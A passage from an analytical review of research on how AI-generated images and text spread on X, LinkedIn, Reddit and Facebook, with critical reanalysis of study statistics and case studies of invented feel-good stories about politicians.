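A small number of accounts may determine how AI content spreads. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, examined 24.7 million posts about the US election from July to September 2024. They used GPT-4o to identify AI images and a smaller language model to identify AI text. About 12% of images and 1.4% of texts appeared to be AI-generated, and 10% of the people who shared images accounted for 80% of the AI images. The published version, *Synthetic politics*, covers only images and reports the same figures for them.

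The 12% estimate may be too high. GPT-4o did well in a test on 2,400 images, but half of those were AI-made, while most images on X are not. If it correctly classified 96% of both AI-made and real images, roughly in line with its test score, the true share would be about 9%, and about three in ten of the images it flagged would be real. The test images also came mostly from AI art pages and a general collection of web pictures, not from political posts.

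AI images were also less concentrated than "10% account for 80%" suggests. The 10% must refer to everyone who posted an image, not just people who posted AI images. About 88,000 people shared a total of about 275,000 AI images. If a tenth of those people had shared 80% of the images, only 55,000 images would be left for the other 79,000 people, who each shared at least one. Measured against everyone who posted an image, the top 10% is about 38,000 people, or 43% of those who shared any AI image. This group looks dominant largely because three quarters of image posters shared no AI images.

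Fake news sharing was far more concentrated among a few users than AI image sharing. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that 0.1% of Twitter users shared about 80% of the fake news during the 2016 US election. Posting AI images, by comparison, seems to have become fairly ordinary.

Some accounts were much more successful with AI images than others. To find them, Chen and colleagues used the *h*-index, which is normally used to rank scientists. An account has an *h*-index of 3 if at least three of its AI posts got at least three reposts each, but fewer than four got at least four. An account with only one reposted AI post therefore scores 1, however many reposts that post got. The researchers called the top 1% of accounts superspreaders, which gave 128 accounts for images and 175 for text.

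Of the 128 image superspreaders, 64 were right-leaning, 24 were left-leaning and 40 had no clear affiliation. Text superspreaders divided almost evenly, with 77 on the right and 74 on the left. Chen and colleagues had no matching list of accounts that were equally successful with human-made images, so we can't tell from these counts whether AI images spread better among conservatives. If conservatives also made up half of that list, the political imbalance would have nothing to do with AI.

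About 83% of the image superspreaders paid for X Premium, whose benefits include priority in replies and searches. This extra exposure may explain some of their success, but people who are already successful may also be more likely to subscribe. The superspreaders' accounts looked more automated on average than those of other people who shared AI content, although the tool for estimating this worked only on accounts created before May 2023.

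In Canada, the accounts that posted the most AI images mostly had few followers. This does not contradict the American result, because the Canadian researchers counted every AI image an account posted, even if nobody reposted it, while the *h*-index is high only for accounts whose AI posts other people repost.

In the cycling group, a superspreader would be someone whose pictures of blocked lanes regularly get dozens of reposts. Such a person could make AI pictures common in the group even if members had no preference for them. To find out whether AI helped the pictures spread, a researcher would have to compare them with photographs posted by the same person.

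### AI writing on LinkedIn

Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, made that kind of comparison with text. They collected 995,629 LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words, written between June 2025 and February 2026. The detector EditLens scored each post from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI had written or edited it. For the 106,968 authors with at least two posts, they could compare posts by the same person, which removes the effect of lasting differences between authors, such as reputation.

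A post with a score 0.1 higher than the author's other posts got 1.5% more engagement (reactions and comments). A typical difference between posts (one standard deviation, or 0.13) corresponded to about 2% more engagement. The score is a rough measure, since posts from before ChatGPT's release averaged 0.39 rather than zero, and EditLens classified 6.6% of them as "AI-generated".

Ten features of the posts accounted for 92.4% of the association, and length was the most important. A post with a score 0.1 higher was 3.0% longer, and posts twice as long got 24% more engagement. By those figures, the extra length accounted for about 0.9% more engagement, or 60% of the 1.5% difference. Links accounted for another 34%, since AI-assisted posts contained fewer of them and posts with links got less engagement. Requests to comment, share or follow, and questions at the end, accounted for about 5%.

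AI may still have had an effect. If people write longer posts because AI makes it easy, then AI increases their engagement through length. But if people put more effort into posts they care about, and both write more and use AI for those, AI may be doing nothing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't rule this out. Either way, almost no difference in total engagement remained that a special appeal of AI prose could explain, although AI-assisted posts still got slightly more comments than their features would predict.

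Authors who increased their use of AI also posted more. Among 6,616 authors whose average score rose by at least 0.1 between the first and second half of their posting history, posting frequency rose by 10.7% and engagement per post by 5.6%. Together, these raised total engagement by about 17%, mostly through an increase in the number of posts (*N* in the branching model). But authors whose scores fell by at least 0.1 also posted 4.5% more often, so AI was probably not the only reason for the increase.

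Engagement rose on LinkedIn, where users mostly did not say they had used AI, but fell on TikTok when creators disclosed their AI use. Disclosure may explain the difference, though the comparison isn't exact because the LinkedIn study covers text and the TikTok study covers mainly videos.

We can learn little about value-based communities from a professional network. People on LinkedIn write for employers, customers and colleagues, often with their careers in mind, and may comment on a post because its author promised them something in return. Users with the highest AI scores wrote about politics in only 1.6% of their posts, compared with 5.9% for those with the lowest. Wu and colleagues had no share counts or information about readers' beliefs. A long, tidy post with a request for comments might do well among recruiters but seem suspicious in the cycling group, where members are used to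 hurried photographs and angry captions.

LinkedIn also differs from other platforms in how its users respond to unreliable sources. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* compared accounts that often spread misinformation with credible ones. Relative to their follower counts, the unreliable accounts got about ten times as many interactions per post on X and nine times as many on Facebook. LinkedIn was the only one of six platforms with no clear difference between the two groups.

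### How common AI content is

Science Feedback, a non-profit fact-checking organisation, and its partners also measured how much misinformation contains AI-made images or video. In October 2025, they randomly sampled posts on topics of public interest in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia, giving more weight to posts that more people had seen. Fact-checkers assessed the posts.

| Platform | Posts that were false or misleading | False or misleading posts that contained AI content |
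|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25% | 24% |
| YouTube | 12% | 19% |
| Facebook | 15% | 7% |
| X | 11% | 4.4% |
| Instagram | 8% | 2.6% |
| LinkedIn | 1% | none found |

Multiplying the columns suggests that AI misinformation made up about 6% of the sampled material on TikTok but only 0.5% on X. Researchers have studied its spread most closely on X, where it is fairly rare. TikTok accounted for 69% of the roughly 34 million views of AI misinformation in the samples. Its feed depends heavily on recommendations, so chains of reposts on X may be a poor guide to how videos spread there.

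More than half of the AI misinformation on both TikTok and YouTube was about health. Invented doctors or imitations of real ones presented some of it. Findings about elections may not apply to these videos, because a group that distrusts vaccines could respond to AI content differently from a group that distrusts a political party.

Fact-checkers' monthly totals are more recent but less representative. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network that monitors disinformation, counts fact-checking articles about content made or manipulated with AI. According to EDMO's report for December 2025, these made up 252 of 1,605 articles that month (16%), a record at the time. The share was about 20% in January 2026. In February, it was 17% (211 of 1,253), according to EDMO (2026). It had fallen to around 11% by May, then rose to 15% in June, according to EDMO's *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026).

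EDMO thinks the June increase was probably due to a fashion for AI-made videos, many of them sexualised, of supporters at the men's football World Cup. Such videos may spread within a community of fans without confirming any disputed belief. The percentages also depend on what fact-checkers choose to investigate, so a rise could mean that AI content has become more common, more popular or more interesting to fact-checkers.

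Some widely reported figures are even harder to interpret. Kapwing, a video-editing software company, opened a new TikTok account and classified the first 500 videos it received. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* says that one in three was "AI slop", while The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* reports a much higher figure for a test of the same size in May 2026. The classification was subjective, and a new account has no history of likes or follows that would place it in a like-minded group. Other tests search for particular topics, but the searches may themselves affect what a platform recommends, as *Drowning in AI Slop* points out.

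AI video production has grown very large. *Measured from the feed* (2026) adds up figures published by six providers of AI video tools to get about 6.2 billion videos a year, including 3.8 billion from xAI's Grok Imagine. But many of those videos may be discarded attempts or private jokes that nobody posts. If a cyclist generates 20 clips of a police car and posts only the best one, all 20 count as production even though the group can share just one.

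## How AI-generated posts fare inside Reddit communities

Totals for a whole platform mix people who agree with a post and people who don't. Reddit makes it easier to study one group at a time because its users gather in subreddits, communities that each have their own topic, rules and moderators. Members of r/Conservative and r/politics can react very differently to the same picture.

### AI images in five subreddits

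Chauhan and colleagues have come closest to measuring how AI images spread in communities with shared views. They collected 5,660 posts from r/conspiracy, r/politics, r/Conservative, r/PropagandaPosters and r/deepfakes. They used one classifier to identify misinformation from a post's text and another to identify AI-generated images. They then grouped posts of the same image into 1,804 cascades.

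| Labels from the classifiers | Average score of a post | Average posts in a cascade | Average hours to first repost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6,321 | 2.32 | 126 |
| AI only | 1,809 | 5.13 | 352 |
| Misinformation only | 35,567 | 2.58 | 2,370 |
| AI and misinformation | 22,991 | 26.96 | 1,388 |

Cascades labeled both AI and misinformation were about ten times as large as those labeled only misinformation and five times as large as those labeled only AI. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that AI imagery and false claims together produce "exceptionally viral cascades".

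By contrast, individual AI posts scored lower on average than other posts, both among misinformation and among everything else. But the averages pool all five subreddits, and scores depend heavily on how many members a subreddit has. If many of the AI images came from a small subreddit, their scores would be low even if its members liked them.

The cascade sizes need more checking, starting with what counts as a cascade. Chauhan and colleagues grouped posts into one cascade if they had the same image address, were copied with Reddit's crosspost function, or looked similar and came from one author. When Reddit had no record of which post someone had copied, the researchers linked the new post to the one before it in time. If 27 cyclists each found a picture of a blocked lane on a local news site and posted it over two years, without seeing each other's posts, this method would link their posts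 in a chain with a depth of 26.

In all four categories, the average depth is exactly the average size minus one, as it would be if every cascade were a chain like this. Depth therefore adds no information. Structural virality, the average distance between pairs of posts, largely restates size as well. For a chain of *n* posts it is:

$$\nu = \frac{n+1}{3}$$

A chain of 27 posts scores 9.3 just because it has 27 posts. The reported average for cascades with both labels is 7.14, compared with 0.74 for AI alone and 0.56 for misinformation alone. (An average of 7.14 is too low for chains of that length, so some cascades must have forked. A forked cascade has a depth of less than its size minus one, so the researchers may have calculated depth from size instead of measuring it.)

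Cascades with neither label, the comparison group, had an average structural virality of 0.19. Any cascade of two or more posts has a structural virality of at least 1, so if single posts count as zero, at least 81% of the comparison group were single posts that nobody reposted.

The evidence on speed is weaker still. Cascades with both labels took an average of 58 days to get their first repost, compared with 15 days for those with only the AI label and five days for those with neither. Chauhan and colleagues nevertheless describe cascades with both labels as spreading faster, because they reached their peak reposting speed after an average of 174 hours, or about seven days. A cascade can't peak before its first repost, so the two figures can't both be measured from the original post. These cascades also lasted about 19 months on average, with one new post every three weeks. That seems more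 consistent with people repeatedly rediscovering an old picture than with rapid sharing.

Chauhan and colleagues don't report how many cascades were in each category, but their totals set a limit. Let *m* be the number with both labels. All the other categories averaged at least 2.32 posts, so:

$$26.96\,m + 2.32\,(1804 - m) \le 5660$$

This gives an *m* of at most 59. If the published figures are rounded correctly, *m* is 47, the only number up to 59 that can produce the reported average of 1.106 subreddits per cascade (52/47). The main result would then come from 47 cascades, at least 42 of which never left the subreddit where they started. Chauhan and colleagues don't report how much cascade sizes varied, and a single cascade of about 1,030 posts would be enough to raise the average of 47 cascades from 5.13, the figure for AI alone, to 26.96.

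The labels are also uncertain. The misinformation classifier agreed with human reviewers on about 80% of 100 post titles, and the image classifier correctly labeled about 91% of 109 test images. If only 5% of the images in these subreddits were AI-made, and a detector correctly labeled 91% of the AI-made images and 91% of the others, about two thirds of the images it flagged would not be AI-made.

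The posts' ages suggest that this happened often. Posts labelled only as AI were 1,313 days old on average. If Chauhan and colleagues collected them in mid-2025, the average post dated from around the end of 2021, before the public could use Midjourney or Stable Diffusion. Some may have been early face swaps, but many were probably edited photographs, posters or ordinary pictures.

Such errors could even create a link between the labels and cascade size. Chauhan and colleagues don't explain how many posts in a cascade had to be labeled before the whole cascade was. If one was enough, larger cascades would be more likely to be labeled by mistake. For example, if the text classifier wrongly flagged 5% of harmless titles, a cascade of two posts would have about a 10% chance of at least one false flag, while a cascade of 27 posts would have about a 75% chance.

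The researchers' prediction models have a related problem. They separated viral cascades from the rest almost perfectly, and the best one had an AUC of 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. By far the strongest predictors were the number of posts flagged as AI and the number flagged as misinformation. Those counts grow with the cascade, because a picture posted 27 times can have 27 flagged posts and a picture posted once can have only one. Since the counts already contain a good deal of information about size, the models' success doesn't show that AI made anything spread.

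Even with perfect labels, the results would not show whether belief-confirming images did better, because Chauhan and colleagues didn't record which side an image favoured and combined communities with opposing views. A fake picture that flatters a Republican might please members of r/Conservative and annoy members of r/politics, but the study would average the two responses together. Comparing the same picture in both subreddits would have been a good start on question (a), whether AI content spreads faster when it confirms beliefs.

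### AI-written comments

Text is easier to compare across communities because there is much more of it. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran an AI detector on comments from 51 large subreddits, posted from January 2022 to December 2024. They kept only comments of at least 250 tokens (very roughly 190 words), since detectors work badly on short texts, and counted a comment as AI-written only if the detector gave that a probability of at least 99%.

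| Type of community | Highest monthly share of AI comments | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 8.46% | r/teenagers, February 2023 |
| Social support | 7.69% | r/malefashionadvice, July 2023 |
| Information seeking | 6.33% | r/askscience, July 2023 |
| Chit-chat | 3.13% | r/funny, May 2023 |
| Discussion | 1.28% | r/politics, September 2023 |

AI comments were rarest in the discussion communities, where people argue about their beliefs. La Cava and colleagues suggest that people go there to express their own views and see little point in having AI write for them. The true shares of AI comments are probably higher, because lowering the detection threshold from 99% to 95% doubled the estimates.

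The r/teenagers figure may be misleading. The detector was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT came out, and the ones the researchers read were repetitive and had no punctuation. The researchers think older text generators produced these comments, but teenagers may have written some of them.

To measure engagement, La Cava and colleagues compared the scores (upvotes minus downvotes) of AI and human comments in each subreddit, month by month. They had enough comments for 102 comparisons and found no consistent difference in 76. AI comments scored higher in 25 of the other 26 and lower in one, r/worldnews in June 2023. More than half of those 26 came from two communities, r/teenagers and one for relationship advice.

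In r/politics, AI comments did better in August and October 2024, shortly before the US presidential election. La Cava and colleagues measured the size of the difference with Cliff's delta:

$$\delta = P(\text{AI scores higher}) - P(\text{human scores higher})$$

The average for those two months was 0.30, meaning that a randomly chosen AI comment would outscore a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time, ignoring ties.

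This is a noticeable advantage, but AI may not be the reason. La Cava and colleagues matched comments only by subreddit and month, so the AI comments could have been on more popular threads or from better-known users. The AI comments were also much longer, averaging 419 words in discussion communities, compared with 253 for human comments. Wu and colleagues found that length accounted for most of the link between AI writing and engagement on LinkedIn, and the same could be true on Reddit.

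In all five types of community, AI comments also expressed more admiration and appreciation, while human comments more often drew on what the writer had in common with others. In the cycling group, an AI might write "great point, and thank you for raising this" and earn some upvotes, but members are more likely to tell each other "same thing happened to me at that junction." An AI could easily write the second comment if asked, so the difference may reflect how people used chatbots in those years more than what chatbots can do.

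None of this measures spread. Upvotes can move a comment up a thread, but people don't normally repost comments. La Cava and colleagues also didn't examine whether a comment agreed with its community, and most comments in a group like the cyclists' would have been too short for the detector.

### Rules against AI content

On Reddit, moderators can also remove a post. If the cycling group allows only real photographs, its moderators may remove the picture of the police car even though every member agrees with it.

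In *AI Rules?*, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024) collected the published rules of nearly 100,000 English-language subreddits. In a sample they checked twice, the share of subreddits with a rule about AI rose from 0.6% in July 2023 to 1.2% in November 2024. Among the largest 1% of subreddits, it rose from 8.4% to 17.1%. Just over half of the AI rules were outright bans, about a quarter were bans with exceptions, and 18% required people to disclose AI use. Communities mostly gave reasons related to quality and authenticity.

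Based on the published percentages, among subreddits with any rules, about 20% of those about art, 17% of those about celebrities and only 1% of those about politics had a rule about AI. Communities therefore restrict AI content mainly where they care how a picture was made. At least in 2024, such rules were rare in political groups, where a picture's message matters most, though some groups may have relied instead on general rules against misinformation or low-effort posts.

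A ban can greatly reduce how far posts spread without changing anyone's opinion. In the branching model, the picture has an *R* of 1.11 in a like-minded audience. If moderators delete a tenth of the posts before anyone sees them, *R* falls to 1. If they delete a quarter, *R* falls to 0.83 and the expected cascade is 6 posts.

Bans also complicate question (c), whether confirmation helps AI content more than human-made content. Suppose members would share 6% of confirming posts and 2% of conflicting ones, whoever made them, and deletion halves both rates for AI posts, to 3% and 1%. The gap between confirming and conflicting posts is then two percentage points for AI posts and four for human-made ones. Someone who looked only at share counts might conclude that cyclists care less about a message when AI made the picture, although they still prefer confirming posts by three to one.

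Moderators may also enforce the rule unevenly. In a group that shares a grievance, moderators probably share it too, and might check a picture more closely if it makes cyclists look bad. None of these studies tested for that.

The best evidence on what happens when subreddits ban AI images comes from *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2024), which compared 24 art subreddits that ban them with 33 whose rules don't mention them, using posts up to the end of 2023. The researchers had no reliable way to identify AI images, so they looked for posts whose posters admitted using AI or whose commenters accused them of it. In 2022 and 2023, these made up only 0.49% of image posts in both kinds of subreddit.

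Among newcomers whose first image post was openly AI-made, 8.6% posted again a month or more later in subreddits with a ban, compared with 17.8% in those without one. Newcomers in general returned more often in subreddits with a ban (23.5%, compared with 18.7%). The AI posters may have left because moderators deleted their work, because members were rude about it or because they had never cared much about the community. Some subreddits probably introduced their bans partway through the period, which would make the bans' effect look smaller than it was.

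Members do some of the enforcement. When someone accused a post of being AI-made, the accusation came within an hour of the first comment about 40% of the time in subreddits with a ban, and under 30% of the time elsewhere. Accused posts also tended to be popular, probably because more people had seen them. If so, members put the most pressure on the AI images that would otherwise spread furthest.

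A community can turn against AI even without a rule banning it. In art subreddits with no such rule, the share of accusations of AI use that had a negative tone rose from about 28% in early 2023 to 51% at the end of the year. In art subreddits with a ban, it rose only from 39% to 42%.

Interviews with 15 moderators in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023) help explain the hostility. Ten of them objected that AI content defeats the purpose of a place where people come to read and see what other people have made. A moderator of r/changemyview, where members post an opinion and invite others to change it, complained about one kind of post because "this is ChatGPT's view". That objection applies even when readers agree with the opinion. The researchers deliberately recruited moderators who restricted AI, so other moderators may be more relaxed about it.

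Some moderators worried more about the arguments that AI content starts. A moderator of r/Zelda, a video game community, described comment sections filling with the same dispute about AI art, with attacks from both sides. A moderator of a political subreddit said members had begun accusing each other of using AI to write comments. In the cycling group, a thread about the police could turn into a thread about image generators, which would distract from the point the poster wanted to make with the picture.

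### Communities built around AI itself

Subreddits differ widely in whether they allow AI-generated work. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, sorted 80 creative subreddits by their AI policies. Several ban AI work, and others allow it within limits, such as one AI post per person per week. r/aianimeart accepts only AI-made images, r/midjourney accepts only images from Midjourney, and r/aiArt forbids members from questioning whether an image is AI-made. Comparing how widely members of r/midjourney and of a painting forum share AI images would therefore mostly show what each group permits.

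Other subreddits are for arguing about AI. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied 15 that oppose AI, four that support it and two where both sides meet. The largest, r/antiai, received 47,035 posts in its first 15 months, and r/DefendingAIArt received 31,936 over the three and a half years of the study. A language model classified posts as toxic if they were rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away. It classified 30.0% of posts in these 21 communities as toxic, compared with 4.4% in four large general forums about AI.

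In these groups, a picture can confirm members' beliefs because of who or what made it. The opponents' subreddits include r/FacebookAIslop, with 9,806 posts. Its members presumably enjoy a ridiculous AI picture because it supports their view that AI pictures are ridiculous. An AI label would make them more likely to share such a picture, and a real photograph would not support their view. In r/DefendingAIArt, an impressive AI picture could confirm the opposite belief. Zhang and colleagues measured hostility and did not track how images spread, so this is only a plausible exception to the general finding that labels slightly reduce sharing.

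*Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) provides some evidence on how news about AI travels in such groups. It compares supporters and opponents of AI after the launch of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. The two groups' initial responses differed by less than 2%, but discussion then spread further from person to person among supporters. The discussion's reproduction number, which corresponds to *R* in the branching model, peaked at 1.81 for supporters and 1.08 for opponents. Supporters' engagement also peaked more than a day later than opponents'.

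This would fit the idea that agreement helps a topic spread if supporters found the news more welcome than opponents did. But some opponents may have welcomed it too, as an embarrassment for American AI companies. It is also a single event, and the posts were about AI but not necessarily written by it.

### Detecting AI together

Groups can sometimes recognise AI content that their members would miss individually. In r/RealOrAI, people post images, videos and audio, and others discuss whether they are real. Anyone who calls something AI-made has to explain why. Some posters already know the answer and send it privately to a bot. After 12 hours, the bot publishes a summary of what the commenters thought.

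In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, Elmas (2026) compared the group's verdicts with the correct answers for 285 of these posts. The group judged 72.3% of them correctly. It recognised 95 of the 119 AI posts but mistook 55 of the 166 real ones for AI.

In signal detection terms, *H* is 0.80 and *F* is 0.33, which gives a *d′* of 1.27 and a *c* of −0.20. Individuals in Xue and colleagues' experiment averaged a *d′* of 0.66 and a *c* close to zero. As a group, r/RealOrAI members therefore seem better at telling real from AI-made content, but they lean towards calling it AI-made. The comparison is loose, because Xue and colleagues used short silent videos, while r/RealOrAI members choose what to post and may prefer items that will fool people.

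Over the year of the study, the odds that the group would call a real item AI-made rose by about 16% a month. The group also became somewhat better at catching AI items, so its overall accuracy did not clearly change. A community that grows more suspicious of pictures will stop more AI images but also reject more real photographs.

About 70% of members' comments that gave a reason mentioned a visible or audible detail, such as odd fingers or a strange voice, while only 4% traced the item to its source. But sources appeared in 21% of the bot's summaries of discussions. One person who finds the original can settle the matter for everyone. Having more people give reasons also seems to help. When at least four people did, the majority of them was right 85% of the time, compared with 65% when only one person did, although the 85% figure comes from just 27 posts.

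The cyclists might have an advantage here, because one of them may have ridden down Station Road at eight that morning and seen no police car. But they lack a reason to check. People join r/RealOrAI to get the answer right, and its rules reward them for it. In the cycling group, a member who says "I was there, and this didn't happen" spoils a picture that everyone else likes. She may also be too late, since about 40% of the cascades that Del Vicario and colleagues studied on Facebook ended within five hours.

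### Beyond Reddit

Comparable studies of how AI posts spread in Telegram channels or fan communities are hard to find. Liu and colleagues cite research on Midjourney's own Discord community, but it covers how members learn to write prompts. Much of the evidence on communities therefore comes from Reddit, where strangers use pseudonyms and anyone can read most of the discussion. In a closed group of neighbours or colleagues, members know who posted a picture and may be slower to call it fake.

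Pixiv, a Japanese art site that requires artists to label AI work, offers a comparison with Reddit. Matatov and colleagues describe a study by Wei and Tyson, which found that the number of new artworks on Pixiv rose by 50% after AI images arrived, but views and comments did not rise with it. This fits Simon and colleagues' point that attention is limited.

*How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (2024) documents Pages that drew large numbers of reactions with unlabelled AI images, including houses, children and wood carvings. Pages broadcast to their followers, unlike groups, whose members post to each other. Facebook's feed also sometimes showed these images to people who didn't follow the Pages, so the reaction counts include an unknown number of non-followers.

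## Documented cases of AI content made for a particular audience

Fact-checkers and journalists often find out who made a picture or which audience its maker had in mind, because they trace individual items back to the accounts that posted them. Platform counts and Reddit data rarely include this information.

### A fact-checker's files

*AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* (2026), which the British fact-checking charity Full Fact worked on with the University of Westminster, assesses 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation from January 2025 to March 2026. The items include videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements from chatbots. People in the UK saw them tens of millions of times, probably a few hundred thousand views each on average. Full Fact describes the collection as a snapshot showing some of the possible effects, so its percentages apply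 only to these 112 items.

The researchers classified the items with a harm model from an earlier four-year project. They judged that 94 items gave people a substantively false or misleading idea, while 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. Full Fact separately checked a clip that shows how an item might be narrowly inaccurate. The clip appears to show the philosopher Hannah Arendt lecturing on totalitarianism. The lecture is AI-generated, but its words paraphrase her published work.

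The researchers also judged that 46 of the 112 items had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, ranging from vigilante violence and financial scams to bad health decisions and changes in attitudes to climate policy. The researchers were assessing potential harm rather than measuring actual harm. Ten of the possible outcomes involved a specific group, such as Muslims, Jews, trans people or the police. The people who might be harmed are often not those who enjoyed the post, so the categories are little help in identifying whose beliefs an item confirmed.

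Fact-checkers' files also can't give a rate of spread, because they leave out the posts that nobody checked. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), false AI content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. Let *c* be AI's share of the checked items and *a* its share of all the items that Full Fact could have checked. Then:

$$\frac{P(\text{checked} \mid \text{AI})}{P(\text{checked} \mid \text{other})} = \frac{c/(1-c)}{a/(1-a)}$$

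If *c* is 25%, an AI item is three times as likely as another item to be checked when *a* is 10%, equally likely when *a* is 25%, and half as likely when *a* is 40%. Full Fact's files contain *c* but not *a*. Even with both, we would only know how likely AI items are to be checked, which depends on what fact-checkers find interesting as well as on what spreads. Meta also pays Full Fact to check posts on its platforms, and the amount depends on how much Full Fact checks, so the files may contain a disproportionate share of Facebook posts.

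Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) reports that four of the charity's fact checks in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025 involved suspected AI content. It warns that this was not a rigorous count, so the growth is as hard to interpret as the growth in EDMO's monthly counts. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports the charity's warning that misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication, so AI is not the usual method.

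### Jacinda Ardern's invented donation

In June 2026, a story spread that Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's former prime minister, had given her earnings from speeches and books to a project for homeless people. The journalist Jeremy Rose says in *AI slop is learning to tell us what we want to hear* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026) that the story was false. It came from a Facebook page called Kindness in Power, which until recently had published little except AI-generated stories celebrating her.

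Rose saw this and two other invented stories for progressives on Facebook. One was about an economist called Eleanor Vance, who had supposedly warned in 1978 about neoliberal attacks on the welfare state. The other described a meeting between Princess Diana and José Mujica, the left-wing former president of Uruguay. Even people with media experience shared the three stories, including a former journalism lecturer, a former foreign correspondent and a former board member of Radio New Zealand.

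Some news sites also passed on the Ardern story. Asia Pacific Report ran it as news under the headline *Former NZ PM Jacinda Ardern donates book, media earnings to homelessness project*, crediting "Kindness in Power Media". The article put the donation at NZ$3.8 million and quoted Ardern speaking at a charity event in Auckland. Radio Free republished it on 17 June. Readers had more reason to believe the story on these sites than on a fan page, whatever they thought of Ardern.

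The story confirmed to Ardern's admirers that she was kind. But Against the Current (2026), a blog that criticises her from the left, also treated the donation as fact. It argued that in nearly six years as prime minister she had defended the status quo instead of dealing with the causes of homelessness. The same false story therefore suited two groups with opposite opinions of her. Ardern still has many admirers and persistent critics. The Spinoff's *It sure looks like people are never going to get over Jacinda* describes a poll in which she was still the country's most popular politician, and a businessman who repeatedly calls her "a national mistake" on Facebook.

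Rose says that admirers and critics share such stories equally but gives no counts, so it is unclear how far the donation story spread. It is also unclear how many people saw a correction. The Diana post had a correction on a linked page, which explained that AI had written the story as a "what if". The link was at the bottom of the post, and Rose doubts that anyone who clicked it would have shared the story.

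### The same good deed with different heroes

Rose's article is the main evidence that Ardern's donation never happened, but fact-checkers have found very similar stories about other people, which makes Rose's account easier to believe. Lead Stories traced one about the Democrat Pete Buttigieg to a page run from Vietnam in *Spam Stories About Celebrities Opening '100% Free Homeless Hospital' Are NOT Real* (2025). Banfield found another on two fake fan pages for an Australian football club in *Collingwood AFL stars targeted by foreign disinformation operation* (2026). Full Fact's *The Facebook pages using AI to flood feeds with bizarre fake stories* describes a series about Nigel Farage, the leader of the right-wing party Reform UK.

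| Hero | Invented good deed | Likely audience |
|---|---|---|
| Jacinda Ardern | gave NZ$3.8 million to a homelessness project | progressives in New Zealand |
| Nigel Farage | gave millions to open homeless support centres across Kent | Reform UK supporters |
| Pete Buttigieg | opened a free hospital for homeless people | American Democrats |
| Nick Daicos, footballer | spent $2 million on a homeless shelter in Melbourne | Collingwood fans |

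The story stays nearly the same and the hero changes to suit the audience. Changing the hero raises *h* in the branching model, but it requires very little knowledge of individual readers, so it involves much less personalisation than the slopaganda argument relies on. Researchers could also use these stories in an experiment. They could show the Ardern and Farage versions to supporters of each politician, with either an AI picture or a real photograph, and get all four rates needed to answer question (c).

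The Farage stories are the best documented. Full Fact recorded more than 380,000 reactions to just over 100 posts from 11 pages, most of them with AI images. Some posts were about other politicians, including Rishi Sunak, the former Conservative prime minister. One post said Farage and his partner had bought a failing dog shelter and rescued 47 dogs. It got 40,000 "like" and "love" reactions, about a tenth of the total, so most posts got far fewer.

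The picture of Farage with one of the dogs carried a visible Google Gemini watermark, yet many commenters seemed to believe the story. One wrote that it would increase his "credibility on the political front". Others recognised that the posts were fake. A watermark is a weaker signal than a written label, and nobody knows how the picture would have done without the watermark.

All 11 pages had paid for Facebook adverts aimed at people in the UK. The adverts reached an estimated 220,000 accounts in total, with some counted more than once. Many showed a picture of Farage with the words "If you still stand by this man, press here". Anyone who pressed identified themselves as a supporter, and a page with many such followers has a like-minded audience for its next story. Some of the 380,000 reactions may therefore be the result of advertising, and the figure does not include shares.

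Several of the 11 pages stayed up until BBC Wales contacted Meta in March, and Meta removed the last six only after Full Fact contacted it as well. Facebook's records showed that accounts in Vietnam helped manage ten of the pages. Full Fact found no link between any of the pages and the politicians they praised.

The success of flattering stories is a little surprising, since Rathje and colleagues found that people shared posts about opponents about twice as often as posts about their own side. Since praise attracts fewer complaints, the operators may find it easier to use. Full Fact's *Fake video of woman complaining about church bells was made with AI* (2026) describes a hostile fake, in which a woman seems to argue that churches should stop ringing their bells on Sunday mornings because the sound disturbs Muslims. The video gives viewers who already think Christian traditions are under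 threat an invented opponent.

### A grandmother who doesn't exist

Some invented people appeal to a taste more than to an opinion. *No, this Otago grandmother is not sewing baskets until her hands hurt* (Schulz, 2026) is about Raewyn Thorburn, an AI-generated 68-year-old who supposedly sews novelty washing baskets in a wool shed in the south of New Zealand. In a popular YouTube video, she says that her ring finger goes numb after a few hours and that these are the last baskets she will make. The website that sells the baskets also shows dozens of other AI-generated retired crafters. The site had cut the price from $152 to $107, and Schulz found the same basket on Temu, the discount shopping site.

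The story suits people who value handmade things and like to support their makers. Unlike the invented donations, it works only if viewers believe it. A Farage supporter might enjoy the dog picture as a tribute even if she suspects it is fake, but few people would pay extra for a basket because a fictional grandmother made it. An AI label could therefore ruin the basket video's appeal while barely affecting the dog picture's. The video's success is also weak evidence of spread, because the sellers may have paid to promote it and viewers who bought a basket did not necessarily share anything.

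### The girl with the puppy

About a week after Hurricane Helene hit the south-eastern United States in late September 2024, people began sharing a picture of a crying girl in a boat holding a puppy. According to Futurism, the picture first circulated in right-wing parts of the internet on a Wednesday afternoon. It spread faster that evening, when the conservative writer Buzz Patterson posted it on X with the caption "our government has failed us again". The pro-Trump activist Laura Loomer then shared Patterson's post.

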